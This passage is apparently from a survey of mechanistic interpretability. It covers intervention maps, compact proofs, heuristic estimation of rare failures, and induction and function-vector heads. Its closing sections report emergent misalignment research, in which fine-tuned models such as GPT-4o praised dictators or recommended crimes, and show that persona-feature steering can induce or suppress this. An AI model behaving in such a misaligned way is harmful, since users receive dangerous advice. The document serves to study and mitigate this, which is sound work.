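Since an unrestricted map can make any algorithm fit, the restrictions on the map are part of the explanation and need their own justification.

| Restriction | Reason to accept it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map onto a few dimensions | Heads and neurons read the residual stream through matrices | Misses variables stored non-linearly |
| Swaps that use activations from real inputs | Keeps each part within its normal range | Little guidance about stronger interventions, such as heavy steering |
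| Tests on new names and wordings | Exposes maps that memorise | May reject a correct account of a narrow behaviour |
| The same search on an untrained network | Measures how much of the score comes from the map | More computation |
| Penalty for complex maps | Counts the map as part of the explanation | Results depend on how complexity is measured |

The linear restriction has the best independent support. If a network stores a property along a direction in the residual stream, the next head or neuron can read it in one step, whereas a property stored non-linearly would take more computation to extract. The restriction still allows variables that span several dimensions. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, but a circle fits into two dimensions, so a linear map can still swap one day for another. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large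 language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. Linear maps can still overfit, however. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps' interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

A penalty for complexity is harder to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that no small change to a good explanation should improve

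log of the probability it gives the data − complexity

By this standard, an eight-layer map has to improve the fit greatly to be worth including. But one can measure complexity by the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may favour different explanations. Testing explanations on new kinds of input avoids having to choose between the measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider success on data that was unavailable when an explanation was devised to be one of the most important reasons to prefer it.

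To defend the claim that GPT-2 small tracks the subject, researchers could find a few directions using one set of names and templates, then swap the activations along those directions on another set, using an untrained network for comparison. If the swaps still had the predicted effects, researchers could use the subject variable to predict which name the network will give a higher probability on similar sentences. They could not claim that this is the only correct description, since another grouping of the same activations might pass the same tests.

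## Deriving a regularity from a mechanism by proof or estimate

Swapping activations tests an explanation only on the prompts someone tries. A stricter test is to calculate the regularity from the explanation. If a network picks the largest of four numbers 99.9 per cent of the time, someone who knows how it does this should be able to use its weights to derive a figure close to that, without running it on every input. This resembles reduction in Nagel's sense, with one network's weights in place of the lower-level laws.

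### A guaranteed accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derives such figures for 151 small transformers. Each has one attention head and no MLPs, and was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37.

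Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but not make it false. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much computation its program needs.

The longest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but explains nothing. Shorter proofs check fewer cases and use the mechanism to cover the rest. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them would alone. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. For the input 5, 12, 40, 9, this means checking inputs made up of 40, 9 and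 5, and inputs made up of 40, 9 and 12. If the network gets all of those right, it also gets the original right. An even shorter proof treats every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Much smaller numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
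| The same, with shared causes ignored | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third needs only 16 times less computation than the second and loses 25 percentage points.

The last two rows differ in how they treat terms that depend on the same quantity. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of 3 + y and z − y, with y between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 2. But a proof that minimizes each term separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, so its lower bound is 3 − 11 = −8, which doesn't guarantee that the right answer wins. Moving the average effect of y from the second term into the first cancels it and recovers the bound of 2. In the real networks, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

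Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, because the tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. Some evidence suggests that these grades track faithfulness. Several of the proofs replace a network's table of attention scores with a simpler one that depends only on the size of the number attended to. For proofs of the same length, networks whose real tables were closer to this form tended to have better guarantees.

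### How small errors add up

A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take the most harmful values possible, rather than ablate them to a neutral value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 and 1,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If they all point the wrong way, they subtract 10, so a proof that uses only their size cannot guarantee the answer. If their signs are independent and random, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, and practically never overturns a lead of 5.

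Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. The strongest pattern in the product is about 620 times as large as the next, so simplifying the product as a whole causes little error. When they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee vacuous. The worst case assumes that the separate errors reinforce one another. They did not, but the only way the researchers knew to show this was to multiply out the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors fail to accumulate.

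### A sum over neurons as an integral

In one case, researchers could use a calculation to justify adding up many neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that these networks represent each number as a point on a circle, but had treated the MLP as a black box and checked what it did by running every input.

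Each of the 512 neurons works mainly at one frequency k, a multiple of 2π/59, and has its own phase φᵢ, which is an angle. For inputs a and b, the neurons at frequency k add to the logit of answer c an amount proportional to

sum of wᵢ × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ is a weight. Yip and colleagues recognised this as a way of estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with wᵢ as its width and the rest of the term as its height. With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum becomes an integral with an exact value:

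∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running once round the circle. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer, so the integral explains why that answer gets the highest score.

To bound the error, one only needs to know how fast the curve can rise or fall. Its slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance from its neuron's phase. Adding this up takes one step per neuron and covers every a, b and c at once. In an idealised network with evenly spaced phases, the results for a = b = c = 0 are:

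| Neurons | Sum (exact value 0.667) | Actual error | Guaranteed limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.785 | 18% | 370% |
| 24 | 0.678 | 1.7% | 123% |
| 128 | 0.667 | 0.06% | 23% |

The guaranteed limit is much larger than the actual error because it does not account for errors cancelling. A rectangle is usually too high on one side of its neuron's phase and too low on the other, and these errors largely cancel. In the trained network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the phases were only roughly even. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency, and the guaranteed limit was 48 to 70 per cent. These limits are still informative because they are below 100 per cent, but they apply to the non-linear part of the MLP's output, not to the network's accuracy.

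On this account, different networks can share the regularity because the sum depends on how evenly the phases cover the circle, not on which neuron has which phase. Removing every second neuron and doubling the weights of the others should therefore do little harm, while removing all the neurons from one half of the circle should do a lot. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In those 100, the actual errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

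The account was still incomplete. The full formula multiplies the sum by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs, so at that frequency the network should hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yet a formula without this factor fitted the network's logits better, explaining 98 per cent of their variance instead of 86. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c)), which favours the right answer most strongly where the main term vanishes. The bound on the main term was valid, but finding this second term required comparing the formula with the actual logits.

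### The presumption of independence

A proof must rule out every way in which errors could line up. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose assuming instead that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation. The default estimate is then

mean of (X × Y) ≈ mean of X × mean of Y

For example, suppose that a neuron outputs max(0, X + Y), where X and Y each follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the neuron's mean output is √((1 + ρ)/π):

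| Correlation of X and Y | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean output | 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Someone who knows only the separate distributions of X and Y can prove that the mean lies between 0 and 0.80. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 0.56, which is a best guess from the structure noticed so far, without a guarantee. If someone then inspects the weights, finds that X and Y both depend on the same earlier neuron and calculates a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.69.

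Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. Roughly one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes differing by 2 up to N. Correcting for known relations between the two, chiefly that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises this estimate by about 30 per cent. The estimate gives a good reason to expect infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it.

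The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many prime pairs, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even. An estimate that misses a single relation can be completely wrong, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone.

Measuring the correlation isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Y equals X or −X. Y is still standard normal and its correlation with X is zero, but X + Y is now 2X half the time and 0 otherwise. The mean output is 0.40 instead of 0.56 because X and Y are dependent in a way that their correlation doesn't measure.

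Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each either 1 or −1 and nobody knows which, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has moved further from it. Someone who chooses which true facts to reveal can exploit this. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a sound estimation method should have, such as giving the same answer when someone repeats or reorders the arguments. They knew of no method with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

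### Estimates against sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. With n samples, this gives little information about events with probability below 1/n. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

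The organisation calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure rather than from the assumption that tested inputs are typical. If a mechanistic estimator has a default guess of 0 for every input, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, the estimator should count only those 100 as 1 and leave its estimate for the others at 0 unless it has an explanation for why the network would output 1 on them too.

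The researchers conjecture a matching sampling principle, which says that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given the weights and an explanation not much longer than them, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. An explanation could satisfy this trivially by stating the answer, so they require the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. By late 2025, they had methods that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems with random components, and partial results for a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights were trained.

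The main result so far concerns MLPs with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with normally distributed inputs and calculate how each layer transforms the distribution, without running the network on any input. They track the mean of each neuron, then the covariances of pairs, then similar statistics for larger groups, up to a maximum order K. They mostly assume that higher-order relations are absent, a more general form of the presumption of independence.

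This works because random weights make different neurons nearly independent. In a network with n neurons per layer, the covariance of two neurons is typically about 1/√n, and the squared error of the whole estimate shrinks as 1/nᴷ. The estimate also includes adjustments for each neuron's dependence on itself, which remains however wide the layer is. When Wu and colleagues dropped these adjustments, the error no longer shrank with width.

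The researchers tested networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. At 256 neurons per layer, their best versions needed about a thousandth as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy with 2 hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth as much with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the estimates were worse than sampling at K = 4, the highest order they tried. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, sampling was often faster because the researchers had not optimised their code. The errors are averages over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network may still be poor.

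The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with 4 hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost always miss an event with a probability of around two in a million. For probabilities of that size, the typical error of the estimates was under 30 per cent.

### Trained and large networks

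Neither method has been applied to a large trained model. The networks with compact proofs have a single layer, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main bottleneck. It explores basing proofs on crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a transformer's attention, such as which tokens get the most, that hold for all small changes to one input. These results are stronger than an observation on a single prompt, but far narrower than a regularity across a task.

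Training makes estimation difficult. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training can make particular high-order relations important, like the one between X and Y in the coin-toss example, and that the method would miss them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reported that on real language models with one to four layers, estimates that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and corrects for this afterwards.

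Both methods also need a precise description of the inputs, such as "all lists of four numbers from 0 to 63" or a normal distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of the requests that users send to a chatbot, and Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem.

Proponents plan to build up the explanation during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes recording structure as training adds it to the network and using the record to improve the estimator. The next steps are to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train the model to reduce that probability. Every network starts out random, so the existing results would serve as the starting point.

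Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026, concedes in *returning to arc* that nobody can predict from the internals of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems. But Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational regularity has an explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they studied. Christiano gives less than even odds to a second claim, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network, so an automated search could find both. Christiano also estimates about a 10 per cent chance that the organisation will reach its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

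The historical argument supports the first claim much better than the second, because mathematicians found both their patterns and the explanations by hand, whereas training has produced networks with trillions of parameters. Small trained networks are a more direct test. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, each trained on a simple task. Of the three that the post examines, the researchers fully understood the smallest but not the largest.

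Success would not necessarily give people an explanation they could follow. *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as long and unreadable as the network's weights, provided an algorithm can use it. Developers could then use it to learn how often a model would fail, and perhaps train the failures away, without being able to say in words what causes them.

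## Broad dispositions: in-context learning and emergent misalignment

Most of the behaviours discussed so far are narrow, such as choosing between two names or picking the largest of four numbers. Researchers also make mechanistic claims about dispositions that appear across thousands of unrelated prompts. These claims involve averaging over tasks as well as prompts, and the name of a disposition may refer to several different measurements.

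### How an induction head works

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is how often a model completes a task correctly after a few examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The other measure is how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones:

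token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls between positions 50 and 500 in a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token, averaged over many texts. The fall was about 0.4 in trained models of very different sizes, so the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

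They proposed that most of this improvement comes from induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Their running example is the opening of *Harry Potter*, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times. The first token of "Dursley" is "D".

1. At the first "D" after "Mrs", a previous token head in an earlier layer records that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head looks for positions whose preceding token was "Mrs". The key at "D" matches this query, so the head attends there.
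3. The head copies the token it finds, which raises the logit of "D".

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even in random text. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by giving the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, and checking whether a head attends to the right token and raises that token's logit. The mechanism should also cause errors when a repeated token is followed by something new. When the text first mentions "Mrs Potter", models give "Potter" a lower probability after they have formed induction heads than before, because "D" followed "Mrs" earlier.

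The term "induction head" itself covers more than one mechanism. GPT-2 seems to have a second version, in which the earlier head copies the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head attends to the next position.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and gave six arguments, most of which are much stronger for small models:

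| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Correlation | Correlation, from few saved copies |
| Making induction heads easier to form shifts both | Intervention | Weak evidence |
| Ablating induction heads removes in-context learning | Strong causal evidence | Not tested |
| Induction heads also do more abstract tasks | Not tested | A few examples |
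| The weights show how the heads work | Reverse-engineered | Plausible by extension |
| Large models resemble small ones | Not applicable | Analogy |

While the models were training on their 2.5 billionth to 5 billionth tokens, induction heads formed and the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models showed neither change, as one would expect if the second step needs the output of an earlier layer. But both changes could have another cause, since models might learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make many other mechanisms possible too.

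Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes the first step unnecessary. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The result shows that induction is enough to produce a large improvement, but a large model may also produce it in other ways.

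Ablation provides the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced the difference, but interactions between heads and MLPs make it harder to say how much of the total the induction heads account for.

For large models, the most interesting evidence comes from individual heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One attended to the corresponding words in other languages when the model was translating. Another, given lists that labelled "June grape" as 1 and "blue pear" as 3, placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both also met the random-sequence definition of an induction head. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but a few examples cannot show what share of in-context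 learning they produce.

### Function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) described another set of heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raise this probability most. Adding the antonym vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model produce antonyms.

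*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no members in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. However, the function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Ablating the top 10 or 20 per cent of heads by induction score therefore also removes many function-vector heads, whose contribution to in-context learning may then be wrongly attributed to induction heads.

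To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ablated up to 20 per cent of heads by one score but spared the top 2 per cent by the other. The results depended on the measure:

| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | In models above 1 billion parameters, about as much damage as random heads | In models above 345 million parameters, the larger fall |
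| Function-vector heads | Much more damage, especially in larger models | The smaller fall, though the gap narrows with size |

They selected and tested the heads on separate tasks, so the few-shot accuracy result does not just reflect how they chose the heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Evidence from small models had therefore been a poor guide to few-shot learning in larger ones.

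### Why the measure changed the answer

A difference between two losses ignores any damage that is equal at both positions. Suppose that two ablations raise the loss as follows:

| Heads ablated | Added loss at token 50 | Added loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Ablating the function-vector heads does more harm at both positions, but only the induction heads seem to matter for in-context learning.

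Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a pattern of this kind in a standard model with 3 billion parameters. The damage from ablating function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing. The function-vector heads still mattered more for predicting late tokens, but ablating the induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more. In two models that reused layers, by copying them during training or by running them repeatedly, induction heads eventually mattered more for late tokens. The relative importance of the two kinds of head therefore also depends on the architecture.

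Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested the link between the two measures in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained a model with 1 billion parameters but ignored its errors on the 31.7 per cent of tokens that it could have predicted by copying an earlier pattern. Only one of its 128 heads ever became a strong induction head, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower, and its token-loss difference got worse during training.

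Yet it could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capital cities, its accuracy averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. When the researchers excluded the right answer from the examples, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. This kind of learning therefore does not require a sudden rise in copying ability, although both models' accuracy was low and some weaker induction behaviour remained. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the token-loss difference only at positions where copying could not help, the two models did not differ reliably.

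Induction heads still matter a lot for tasks that depend on repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zero-ablating all of them reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A larger model's performance also fell sharply but stayed above chance.

However, a few top-scoring heads may be only part of the mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that ablating the five strongest induction heads in several models removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the gain from repetition. In the four models where these five heads mattered by themselves, the effect of ablating them plus the effect of separately ablating the other heads in the same group was well over the effect of ablating the whole group. This negative interaction suggests that the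 heads depend on one another.

### Opposing heads under one label

Function-vector heads are not a uniform group either. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models examples of an unstated rule, such as "answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7". Some of the heads that responded to the examples supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Wang calls them writers and cancellers. The effects of zero-ablating them on the logit difference were:

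| Model and type of rule | Writers | Cancellers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, thresholds and equality | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1B, remainders | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

Removing the cancellers alone raised the first model's accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent, but someone who ablated both groups together would conclude that these heads hardly matter. A head's role also depends on the task. The cancellers from one rule task supported the right answer when the model had to produce antonyms.

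To justify the broad claim that function-vector heads explain few-shot learning, researchers would have to find the same pattern across new tasks, prompt formats and larger models. They would also have to report the heads' effects separately for each task, so that opposing effects could not cancel out. Yin and Steinhardt's evidence comes close to this for models of up to 7 billion parameters and short tasks with one right answer. It does not support the same claim about the other behaviours that people call in-context learning.

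### What a difference of means assumes

For dispositions without a single right answer, researchers usually look for a direction instead of a list of heads. They run the model on prompts or answers that show some trait and on others that do not, then subtract the average activations:

direction = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Using this vector to explain or control the trait in general relies on three assumptions. The examples must not differ systematically in anything else, since averaging removes only differences unrelated to the trait. The trait must shift activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt. Later layers must respond to that shift in roughly the same way wherever someone adds it.

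The second assumption fails if a trait has several forms. Suppose harmful medical advice shifts two coordinates by (2, 0) and harmful financial advice shifts them by (0, 2). With equal numbers of each, the difference of means is (1, 1), which matches neither shift. Adding it may still increase both kinds of harmful advice, so successful steering would not reveal that there were two features.

If a model's harmful answers are shorter than its harmless ones, the direction found by comparing them will partly encode length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that training on a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but the apparent correction depended on surface features such as response length. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Nadaf avoided differences in wording by running the model twice on the same answer, once after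 describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious.

Function vectors are plain averages, but they show how badly a vector can transfer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven relations, such as "is the opposite of", from prompts in different formats. In four models, vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. They also selected a different set of heads, whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, and summed these to form what they call concept vectors. They then added both kinds of antonym vector to a prompt ending in "salty", where the model would otherwise have given a French translation:

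| Source of the vector | Largest gain from function vector | Largest gain from concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| French examples | "su", 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple-choice examples | Opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The function vector worked best when the formats matched. When they differed, it carried over the language or punctuation of its source ("su" begins *sucré*, French for "sweet"). Concept vectors usually had smaller effects but were more consistent. Patching between formats still identified the same function-vector heads, so the finding about which heads matter held across formats better than the finding about the vector they produce. Researchers can also extract a vector from each prompt, as *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) does, and check how much the vectors vary before averaging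 them.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code; for example, it praised dictators or recommended crimes. They named this effect emergent misalignment. It mostly did not occur when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

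According to Nadaf, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent were on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Any misalignment rate therefore depends on the questions, the judging model and the two thresholds, as well as on the model being tested.

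Emergent misalignment occurs in many models, but unevenly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and extended the study to 12 open models. They found that it appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied across questions and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict its score on that question afterwards.

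The contrast between insecure and educational code, which defines the effect, does not always appear either. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions. Training on the insecure version led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and training on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, the reverse of the original result.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. A mechanism that explains the overall rate may therefore not explain which harmful things a model does.

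### Persona features

A team at OpenAI looked for internal causes in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They first showed that the effect did not depend on code. Wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also produced it, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the toxic persona feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activation also separated every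 misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

Their explanation is that the model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because this makes the training answers more likely, and those characters also behave badly in other ways. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

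However, the ten features in GPT-4o had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors. Six of the ten had some connection with sarcasm. The fine-tuned models' patterns of bad behaviour differed by dataset, and none matched the pattern that any single feature produced. A single misalignment score or direction would hide these differences.

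### One direction across fine-tunes

Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets produces nearly the same internal direction. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and mostly found values above 0.8. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that also make a simple account plausible. In them, a rank-1 adapter, which is a small addition to the weights that can write along only one direction, was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

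The similarity partly reflects which datasets the researchers compared. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the direction does not always transfer to models trained on other kinds of data. In a model that had learned to give bad medical advice, ablating the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised the misalignment rate, whereas ablating the model's own direction lowered it. The initial rate was only about 4.5 per cent, but the result still shows that whether ablating a direction raises or lowers misalignment can depend on the training data.

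Models with matching directions may produce them with different heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the same heads recur across three fine-tuned models, whether those heads affect behaviour, and whether they have the same function in each model.

Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct tested causation more directly. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he extracted a small set of directions that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. Their effects depended on when and how he intervened:

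| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without intervention | 27.7% |
| Removing the directions from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Removing random directions throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Adding the directions to the original model, at the largest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36 per cent of its misalignment (uncertainty range 17 to 52 per cent). The directions therefore seem necessary for the disposition to form, but not for most of its expression afterwards. Removing them during training also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour as well as from extending it to other subjects.

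Small changes in method can reverse the result. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, described by Nadaf, steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They suggest that training compensated for the subtracted direction, whereas projecting the direction out fixes the activations' component along it at zero. They trained only one model per condition, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

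### Mechanism, handle or summary

A direction could be the mechanism of a disposition, a handle that controls it, or a summary of several features. These make different predictions:

| If the direction is | One would expect | Evidence in emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Removing it from a trained model ends the behaviour, whatever data caused it | Removal eliminated about a third, and a direction from other data made things worse |
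| A handle | Changing it changes the behaviour, but changing other directions may do so too | Ten features in GPT-4o each did so |
| A summary | Its parts produce different forms of the behaviour | Different features led to illegal advice or to factual errors |

The honesty direction is further evidence that many different interventions can change emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model reduced the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. This does not show that a lack of honesty is the whole mechanism of emergent misalignment.

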